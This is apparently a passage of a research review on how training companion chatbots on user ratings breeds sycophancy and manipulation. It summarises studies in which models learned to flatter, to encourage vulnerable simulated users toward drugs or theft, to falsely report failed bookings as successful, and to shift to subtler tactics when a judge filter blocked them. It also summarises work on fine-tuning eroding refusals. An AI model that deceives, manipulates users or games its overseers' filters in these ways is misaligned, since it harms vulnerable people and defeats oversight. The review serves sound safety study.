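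The team concludes that the data don't support the simple claim that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. Preferred answers were often more agreeable where agreement was appropriate, but people preferred unwarranted agreement only with particular combinations of users, claims and instructions. That is a fair reading of the averages, but it is less reassuring for companion apps. About 86% of the Arena examples included factual claims and only 18% included moral or interpersonal ones. Arena voters rewarded agreement most in the moral or interpersonal conversations, which would be much more common among people who talk to a companion about their quarrels.

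Both Arena voters and crowdworkers tended to prefer answers that went along with contested claims about AI, including beliefs about an AI's feelings or its special connection with the user.

### What could explain the contrast

Differences in topic can't fully explain the contrast. Community Alignment contains far more conversations about morality and people's views of themselves than the other two datasets, but the contrast appears even when all three are compared on the same kind of claim. Language doesn't seem to explain Community Alignment's small overall margin either, since the margin was just 0.7 points among its English conversations. The team also analysed Community Alignment's American annotators separately, but there were too few comparisons on invalid moral claims to report.

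Users' attitudes probably matter. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of people who signal that they don't want disagreement, and such people preferred agreement more strongly. For unverifiable claims, the more agreeable answer in Arena led by 17.2 points when the user seemed closed to criticism and by 5.3 when the user seemed open to it. When Arena users made invalid claims but invited criticism, the less agreeable answer led by 3.5 points. Someone who opens a companion app to feel better after an argument is probably not inviting criticism.

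Raters may also judge answers differently when the problem is their own. An Arena voter who asks whether she was right to cut off her sister is judging an answer about her own life, while a crowdworker asking the same question is playing a role. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the preference for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena voters but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among crowdworkers, which fits this explanation. People may want support most when they face a serious decision themselves, and become more careful when the decision is someone else's. But the high-stakes conversations in the two datasets may differ in other ways.

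Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and asked five crowdworkers to compare a correction with an answer that agreed. The crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception and could not look anything up. They mostly preferred corrections that explained why the user was wrong, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 drafts for its high reward score. The experiment had no comparison group of people who believed the misconceptions, so it did not measure how differently they would have judged.

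The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on human preference judgments, scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but the agreeing answers still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. If users have similar preferences, a companion that disagrees curtly will get poor ratings even when it is right, and the model may learn to avoid disagreeing rather than explain itself better.

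Instructions are another possible cause. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to choose the more helpful answer, while Arena voters could choose for any reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have been more conscious of values. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it by giving people the same answers with different instructions.

The answers people chose between also differed. Arena's pairs usually come from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also be the better written one. Community Alignment used negatively correlated sampling, which generates answers that differ from one another, because its creators had found that a model's ordinary answers are too alike to reveal many of people's preferences. These answers seem to have differed mainly in ways other than agreeability, since 70% of the pairs tied on agreeability. An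 annotator choosing among four answers with different outlooks has many reasons to prefer one besides being agreed with.

Researchers could separate these causes by showing the same pairs of responses to the users who asked and to outsiders, and giving half of each group written guidelines. The three datasets don't allow this comparison. Experiments in which people discuss their own problems with a sycophantic model come closer.

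### How a local preference becomes a broad habit

In principle, a preference that appears only in some conversations should affect only those conversations, because the drift-penalty formula applies to each prompt separately. A perfect reward model could then favour agreement when the user is right and correction when she is wrong. But a real reward model is given only the text and the label, so it has to infer whether the user was right, which is much harder than recognising an agreeable answer.

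Suppose a dataset has 800 comparisons in which the user's claim is valid and 200 in which it is invalid. People choose the more agreeable answer 57% of the time when the claim is valid but only 45% when it is invalid, or 54.6% overall. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones will score agreeable answers slightly higher in both cases, even though people preferred a correction when the claim was invalid. Best-of-N sampling can then turn even this small bonus into a strong tendency to agree.

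Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train a model on the three datasets to test it. They ran a related experiment on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using an AI judge instead of human choices. They instructed the judge to reward values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, which they had picked because these seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. For supportiveness, the difference was 6 points. The training carried over to new messages, but the effect was modest, and in some of the instructions the team plainly told the judge to penalise disagreement.

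Most sycophancy in general assistants may arise before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of their training. On each of three tests, every model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a test of social sycophancy based on ELEPHANT, scores rose from 41–53% to 75–84% during supervised fine-tuning.

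This weakens the case for blaming human preferences in general. A companion app's ratings could still contribute to flattery, because Yang and colleagues studied only general assistants and their usual training data. Their results also suggest that a small deployer probably starts with a model that already flatters, whatever its own users prefer. If it fine-tunes that model on messages that users liked, it will be using the ratings in supervised fine-tuning, the stage that contributed most to social sycophancy in the models they studied.

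### What is missing for companion apps

No published study appears to have analysed a companion app's ratings in this way, not even the ratings Chai shared with outside developers during its competition.

Arena votes are an imperfect substitute for ratings from companion apps. An Arena voter compares two answers, and seeing a candid one next to a flattering one may make the flattery more obvious. A companion user normally sees one message and decides whether to react to it.

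The Meta grader would need changes before anyone could use it on companion chats. It doesn't treat what a model writes in a fictional character's voice as the model's own endorsement. That makes sense for a story, where a villain who praises a robbery isn't giving advice. But if a user asks her companion whether to stop taking her medication, the answer matters just as much when it comes from a character, so the grader would have to detect when the user is no longer role-playing.

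Companion apps also tend to give the model information about the user, which can make its answers more agreeable before anyone rates them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. The invented users had clearer opinions than most real people, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. Still, if every draft a companion produces favours the user's view, the user's ratings will contain few examples where they preferred a good correction.

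Retries and edits would suit this kind of analysis better than thumbs because each gives a pair of answers to compare. Chai's votes between two replies would be better still. A company could use these votes to check whether its users favour agreement mainly when they are right, as people often did in the public datasets, or also when they are wrong about a quarrel, as Arena voters did.

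## Training on simulated users who can be manipulated

Counting which answers people prefer gives a company some idea of what its training will reward. It doesn't show how extreme a model's behavior will become under that training, or what happens when only a few users reward answers that harm them. Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to exploit real people in distress, so they have mostly used language models to simulate the users.

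### The incentive to influence the rater

A thumbs-up depends on the person giving it as well as on the answer. Suppose the user who plans to resign tomorrow asks her companion for advice. The companion could get a thumbs-up by advising her well, by leaving out the risks, or by making her feel that a low rating would hurt its feelings. The log would contain the same label in each case, and training would make whichever reply got it more probable. If some replies happen to sway the rater, training will favour them whether or not the advice is good, even if the model doesn't intend to manipulate anyone.

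*Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives a rule of thumb for predicting such behaviour: if a capability would help a model do better in training, it will probably emerge, even if there is little sign of it yet. One of its main examples is deception, where a model fools its human supervisors instead of doing the intended task. But an incentive to deceive doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do so, because training can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes produces, and a better answer may be an easier way to get the same rating.

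In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on feedback from simulated users would learn to manipulate them. They distinguish feedback gaming, which exploits a weakness the user already has, from feedback tampering, which changes the user more deeply, for example by altering what the user wants. Their experiments are about gaming because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

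### Four kinds of conversation

The team started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which already had ordinary safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Most runs sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round, so each group had only ten per environment. The team trained the model on both groups with KTO, a method for training on single answers marked good or bad, and used the new version in the next round.

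Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 130,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice and had to learn strategies that worked on new users.

| Setting | The simulated user | What raised the ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or theft | Support for doing it | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
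| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Having taken the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

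Before training, the model behaved well in almost all the conversations, apart from some in the advice setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine taken from work to buy tickets. The trained model approved of the plan, described it as a temporary loan, and gave advice on how to avoid getting caught.

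KTO only compares replies the model produced and does not search for clever strategies. The team had also expected safety training to make harmful replies rare. But small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough for the model to learn which changes raised the ratings.

The user's weakness differs between settings. In therapy talk, the user wants encouragement that a good adviser would withhold. In the booking setting, the user's wishes are reasonable, but even a user who isn't gullible can't tell a true report from a false one without seeing the error message.

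Larger models behaved similarly. Williams and colleagues repeated the training on versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour increased significantly. They spent less effort tuning the training for these models, so they regard the results as a lower bound.

### When one user in fifty is vulnerable

In these first runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for a hidden booking error but not for therapy conversations, where many people would value hearing a hard truth. The team therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users rated encouragement highly. The others, as Carroll explains in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, preferred compassionate replies that set boundaries.

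The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. Vulnerable users' profiles included traits such as being easily convinced by the therapist or too dependent on it. The other profiles suggested that the user made independent decisions. The profiles did not include how either group would rate replies, so the chatbot had to learn this from the ratings.

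Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others much as it had before training. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable share fell.

The team also tested a model trained with 10% vulnerable users on two versions of the same simulated user, a man who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was afraid exhaustion would make him lose his job. Both versions had the same history and sent the same message. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to use the drug again. When it described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model congratulated him on staying clean and challenged his belief that he needed the drug for work.

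This result follows from the ratings, which are highest for a model that tells the two groups apart. A model that encouraged everyone would lose ratings from the 98%, and one that encouraged no one would miss the high ratings available from the 2%. Even a share this small can supply plenty of examples. If an app collects 100,000 ratings a week and vulnerable users rate as often as everyone else, 2,000 of those ratings come from vulnerable users.

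### Why averages and benchmarks miss it

Suppose an app has 10,000 users, 200 of them vulnerable, and each has one conversation. Before training, the vulnerable users rate the chatbot 4 out of 10 on average because it won't encourage them, and everyone else rates it 7. The overall average is 6.94. After training, the chatbot behaves harmfully in 90% of conversations with vulnerable users, and their average rating rises to 9. Everyone else still rates it 7.

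| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, 200 vulnerable users | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| Average rating, 9,800 other users | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Average rating, all users | 6.94 | 7.04 |
| Harmful conversations, vulnerable users | 0% | 90% |
| Harmful conversations, all users | 0% | 1.8% |

The company would see its ratings improve slightly. If its staff read 50 conversations chosen at random, they would have a 40% chance of finding no harmful ones. If they did find one, they might well take it for a stray mistake, since the other 49 would look fine. They would have to sort conversations by type of user to discover that the chatbot was failing nearly everyone in one group.

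A general benchmark is even less likely to reveal the problem, because its prompts usually contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test of toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that sometimes include what the user thinks the answer is. In the other, it gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful behaviour. When 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

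The benchmarks didn't detect the behaviour because they didn't test anything similar enough. It carried over easily to topics the team had held back from training, and sometimes to other settings. For instance, a model trained only in the advice setting learned to lie consistently about bookings.

Reading a model's reasoning may not help much either. When the team asked the therapy model to write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it occasionally wrote openly about exploiting someone. The training had not involved written reasoning. Williams and colleagues point out that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but a company that searched it for bad motives would still rarely find any.

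### Safety data and judge models

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that a small deployer might also consider. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. They used two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each comparison into one good and one bad example for KTO. This reduced harmful behaviour somewhat in some settings but wasn't very effective, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples.

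In therapy talk, the safety data improved the model's benchmark scores without reducing the harm. A model can learn to behave well in most situations from general examples of good behaviour, while still learning from the ratings to treat vulnerable users differently. A company that added safety data and then checked a benchmark would conclude that the data had worked.

The other remedy was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, check the conversations before training and veto the harmful ones. The team tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a graded scale that allowed a stricter cut-off. In another version, they used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, generally more than safety data did, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

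Filtering the conversations with a judge failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce such conversations from borderline examples that the judge had passed. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently earn higher ratings, a model can learn to be more indulgent than any example it has seen.

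Since the judge detected harm well in those two settings, a company could also use it to block replies before users see them, as Chai did with its filter. This would stop much of the harm from reaching users, though it wouldn't undo what the model had learned. The judge would be less useful in the booking and advice settings, where it missed much of the problematic behaviour.

For bookings, the judge was even told that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them counted as deception. Filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all. This is harder to detect, because friendly doubts about a plan can be good advice, whereas a false confirmation comes to light when the user turns up without a ticket. Carroll compares the process to "whack a mole", in which a subtler behaviour can replace each one that a company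 removes, as long as the ratings still reward manipulation.

### What the model knows about its rater

Recruited raters have weaknesses too. They get tired, they can't check everything, and a confident tone may impress them. But Williams and colleagues argue that a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. In contrast, users who rate a model's answers reveal a great deal about themselves in their messages. The distinction is less clear when recruited raters hold their own conversations with a model, as some did for HH-RLHF, because they then reveal something about themselves too.

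A companion app gives the model even more information, because the character's description, which the user often writes, can specify that the character adores her and always takes her side.

The team ran several follow-up tests, with half of the users vulnerable, to see what information the model needed to target them. It learned to do so even when the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. It learned faster than it had with the original traits, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first.

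When the two groups had identical opening situations, the model had to work out who was who from the conversation. It learned the harmful behaviour but made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Williams and colleagues expected these figures to depend on the share of vulnerable users, and a little algebra shows why. Say a harmful reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by g points and lowers anyone else's by l points. If the model can't distinguish them at all and a share p of users is vulnerable, the harmful reply pays only if

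p × g > (1 − p) × l

If a model treats all users alike, manipulation raises its average rating only when the gain from vulnerable users outweighs the loss from the rest. When half the users are vulnerable, the gain per vulnerable user only has to exceed the loss per other user, but when 2% are vulnerable, it has to be more than 49 times as large. The model is therefore at risk of learning to manipulate a tiny minority mainly when it can recognise them.

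A larger minority of users can affect everyone even if the model can't recognise them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on simulated users whose emotional reaction served as the reward. In the standard version of this training environment, 24.6% of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The team varied that share from 0% to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in half of them.

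The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, and each extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model also cleared more of the posters who weren't at fault and distinguished the two groups just as well as before, so it had lowered its standard for taking anyone's side. If the trend holds for small shares, which the team didn't test, 2% of validation-seekers would raise the figure by less than one point.

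Asking for honesty made little difference. Wrongful endorsement rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't ask. A companion app user who wants candor could therefore get more flattery because of what other users reward.

When Zhang and colleagues gave their model each user's goal during training, it behaved much more like the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest. This later study, by a different team using a different model and training method, supports the finding that models can learn to target users. It adds the condition that the model must have information about what each user wants, because without it training makes the model equally indulgent with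 everyone.

Standard tests also didn't detect this change. On Sharma and colleagues' tests, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, and their scores on ELEPHANT's measure of validation didn't rise. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising endorsement, but the results varied between training runs. They suggest adding users who reward being challenged, which would be easy in a simulation. Developers of a companion app can't choose their users this way, but they could give more weight to ratings from people who say they want candour.

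### How much simulated users can show

An obvious objection is that no real people were manipulated, because a language model played the users and the researchers specified what those users would like. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations were also contrived. A real booking tool doesn't fail every time, and people who take up a harmful habit don't reliably give their adviser better ratings afterwards.

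Their reply is that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, and did not try to estimate how common it is. For that purpose, the simulated ratings need to resemble those of only a small minority of real users. They give four reasons to expect such a minority:

- Some people reward validation.
- Some rate an answer before its bad effects appear.
- Some can't see what the chatbot has actually done.
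- Some deliberately use ratings to encourage harmful behaviour.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) separately supports the last of these. It examines how ordinary users who can only rate a model's outputs could change the answers everyone else gets. The first is consistent with the Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims.

The 2% result is a good answer to the complaint that most people are not like the simulated users, but it is less convincing on how easily a model in a real app would learn from the few who are. The simulation rated every conversation, and each score was an average over the ratings the simulated user might have given, which removes much of the noise. Real users rate few messages, and a single tap might reflect a passing mood. The result also relied on profiles that made the vulnerable users recognisable. With noisier ratings and vaguer cues, a model might need many more examples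 to learn to target vulnerable users, or might never learn to do so.

Real companions, however, can learn about someone over months of conversation. The team tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but the training became too unstable to produce more harm than the short conversations had. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about slow manipulation, such as gradually making a user more dependent.

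Williams and colleagues also cited an experiment with real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers under time pressure. They reported that RLHF made the model better at convincing people it was right but no better at the tasks. Williams and colleagues reasoned that if this could happen with outside raters, it should happen even more easily with users.

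That support has since weakened. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the experiment's code. Carroll also co-led the manipulation study, so the critique weakens evidence for Carroll's own conclusions. In the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward only how persuasive an answer sounded.

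When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults and switched to a newer model in one version of the task, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming task. In a reply included in the critique, Wen's team defends the design by arguing that many companies also shorten their training texts and that real raters don't have time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They question how much of it occurs in ordinary training with recruited raters.

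### Evidence from real people and newer models

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about simulation. It had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and judge them, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order overall, but they predicted individual preferences poorly, brought up different topics, and behaved differently over the course of a conversation. Simulated users may therefore be a fair guide to the general direction in which ratings push a model, but a worse guide to which individuals it would learn to exploit.

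Two of the four models had been trained on ratings that real people gave two years earlier. Both were more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user than the alternatives, and participants preferred them. One had been adapted to each person's own ratings and the other trained on everyone's ratings together, but adapting to the individual brought only a marginal gain. This fits a general shift towards flattery better than precise targeting, although the study wasn't designed to identify vulnerable people and had limited ratings from each participant.

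Habits learned from simulated users can also work on real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Real people then chose one trained model's sales pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The same training raised that model's rate of misrepresenting products from 2.3% to 2.6%. Across all the tasks, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, mostly from a low base. The largest increase was in false claims in one model's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou did not test whether the false claims won people over.

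Newer models can exploit a vulnerability without any such training if a company instructs them to push a product. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in everyday conversations with simulated customers. Twelve of them used a customer's distress or money trouble as a reason to accept the company's preferred option. The nine open models exploited customers at a rate 10.4 percentage points higher when the customer said money was tight than when the customer said it was no issue. Anxiety raised the rate by 6.7 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, which is mildly reassuring, but a companion app has more to gain from a user's loneliness than a shop assistant does.

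The experiment shows that many current models can already work out how to influence a person from what that person has disclosed, and ratings could reinforce this. But these models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what ratings would teach them. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the exploitation. General-purpose models acting as judges, much like the filter Williams and colleagues used, averaged at most 62% accuracy. Detectors trained specifically for the task reached 79% but did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data.

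## What fine-tuning does to a small team's model

In the simulations, some users rewarded harmful answers and the model learned to give them. A small team's model can get worse even if none of its users want anything harmful, because fine-tuning can also undo some of the original developer's training. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, has often been trained to refuse dangerous requests before its release. The small team did none of that training and may have nobody on staff who would notice the model refusing less often.

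### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model more likely to give harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers. They then sent the models 330 requests that break Meta's or OpenAI's usage rules and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. They suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might have worked against refusing.

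Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, using eight newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made 138 fine-tuned versions, most of them with 1,600 examples and LoRA, a cheap method that trains only a small set of added weights. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7%. It complied with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on general instructions, and with 54% to 84% after training of all its weights.

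Fine-tuning on general instructions usually weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on school mathematics or medical exam questions rarely did. Companion chats are open-ended, so they probably resemble the instructions more than the exams, though Cao and colleagues didn't test any. Changing only the random seed shifted results by up to 26 points, so a team that retrains every month can't rely on last month's safety test.

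Cao and colleagues also looked for signs of forgetting inside the models. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last position before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models refused less often but still carried the information that a request was harmful. This counts against forgetting as the cause, although a probe can't show what information a model uses.

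Fine-tuning a model to play a character can weaken its refusals further. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on dialogue for each of 95 characters. On average, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 75%. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer from the horror films, refused only 24%, while the one trained as Stephen Hawking refused 89%. A companion app usually runs many characters on one model, so popular messages from a villain could end up in the same training data as those from a gentle friend. The study doesn't show whether the villain's behavior would then spread to other characters.

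Training on preferences has a similar effect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter model that had learned to refuse harmful requests and trained it with DPO on 60,000 preference pairs labelled by an AI judge. Its refusal rate fell by 32 points. The rate fell by 24 points in a nearly identical model that had been trained on safety-related text at the end of its pretraining. Before the preference training, the two models had scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. A team that compares open models by their test scores therefore can't tell which one will keep refusing harmful requests.

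Narrow training can also change behaviour far outside its subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the study (2026), the model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated test questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave none. Because the training code was itself harmful, the result is weak evidence about training on pleasant conversation, but it is more relevant to an app whose users consistently reward one kind of bad advice.

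### Training a model to be warm

Most companion chats contain nothing a model should refuse, so the more common danger is that a friendlier model becomes less willing to tell people they are wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this without using any ratings in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

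The team tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. It asked each question on its own and again with remarks about the user's feelings or beliefs. The table gives the increase in wrong answers after warmth training, averaged over models and tests.

| What the user's message contains | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
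| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These averages are smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the article's abstract, but still large for a change that was supposed to affect only style. The damage was greater when the user expressed sadness, even if they expressed no wrong belief. This is particularly worrying for companion apps, because people often open them when they feel low.

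Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to check that warmth was responsible:

- **General damage.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Shorter answers.** The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
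- **Fine-tuning itself.** The team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- **Instructions instead of training.** Telling three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, also tended to increase errors, but less strongly and less consistently.

The cold models are the most convincing control because they rule out the conversations and the training procedure as the cause. It is less clear which part of warmth causes the harm. The team defined warmth to include validating language as well as empathy and informality, so some of the sycophancy may have come directly from the rewritten examples. A model trained to be kind without validating everything might do better.

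The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' results. This may be because Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included refusals in their training conversations. They also trained the open models with a learning rate one-twentieth of the one Cao and colleagues used for LoRA. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights. Either choice could have kept the models refusing harmful requests, and a small team could copy both.

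A team that fine-tunes on messages its users liked may make its model warmer without intending to, since training on users' heart reactions made Meta's assistant more cheerful. If the companion's most popular replies are the ones that comfort people, a model trained on them could learn to comfort a user who is about to resign, and also to agree that her savings will last a year when they won't.

### Learning from ordinary conversations

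In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Meta put a research chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online in the United States. Visitors could mark a reply as good or bad and say what was wrong with it. Meta planned to use this feedback to improve later versions. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues then used BlenderBot logs to learn from what people did after each reply. Human judges found the new replies better overall, but optimising for longer conversations could make them more controversial or unfriendly, while optimising for positive reactions could make them less so.

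*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines the complaints and corrections that people write during a chat. It reports that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer. Training on this feedback improved results on MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability, but not on a harder test. When a stronger model used the complaints to rewrite the bad answers, its versions were not necessarily better than the answers it gave without seeing the complaints.

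Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the usual tests miss much of the benefit, because AI judges tend to favour general improvements in style over real corrections. In their experiments with real conversations, revisions that used the feedback fixed the user's problem 16% to 27% more often. The two studies measure different things, and both may be right. A complaint is a good guide to repairing one answer, but it may do little to make a model better at difficult tasks in general. A small team will probably get more from complaints by looking for recurring faults than by training on every complaint.

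### A model trained on Reddit reactions

Votes are easier to collect than written complaints. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used the scores that Reddit users give each other's comments to train a 1-billion-parameter reward model. It learned from about 360,000 comments to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as high as the one it answered, and it was right 71% of the time. They then used it to train six models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 examples, once with ordinary chat prompts and once with Reddit conversations. All the experiments took 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor, well within a small team's budget.

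| Measure | Models that improved, ordinary prompts | Models that improved, Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Less stereotyping | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Less toxic language | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Less sycophancy | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Truthfulness | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The gains in humour were small. The largest was from 0.498 to 0.527, and the test measures whether a model can recognise a joke, not whether it can be funny. In its abstract, a related paper, *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (2026), also reports more engagement. But *KARMA* does not measure engagement, and it describes the related paper as having no empirical evaluation.

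The side effects depended on both the reward and the conversations used in training. Toxic language usually became less common after training on ordinary prompts, but training on Reddit conversations increased it in half the models. Stereotyping fell overall, but racial bias did not fall in the same way, and Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model introduced some of it. They conclude that the reward harmed truthfulness in every condition, but in their results three models became more truthful after training on Reddit conversations. The starting models had no alignment training, so the study can't show how Reddit scores would affect existing safeguards.

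Scott and Roberts also gave a second reward model the name of the Reddit community and the time of each post. It predicted scores better, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained with it became more toxic and more sycophantic than the original, whereas training with the first reward model had reduced both. A companion app could make the same mistake by giving its reward model the character's name or the hour of day. Like the kind of chat in Meta's logs, these can predict thumbs without showing which reply was better.

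### Twenty-five thumbs-down a day

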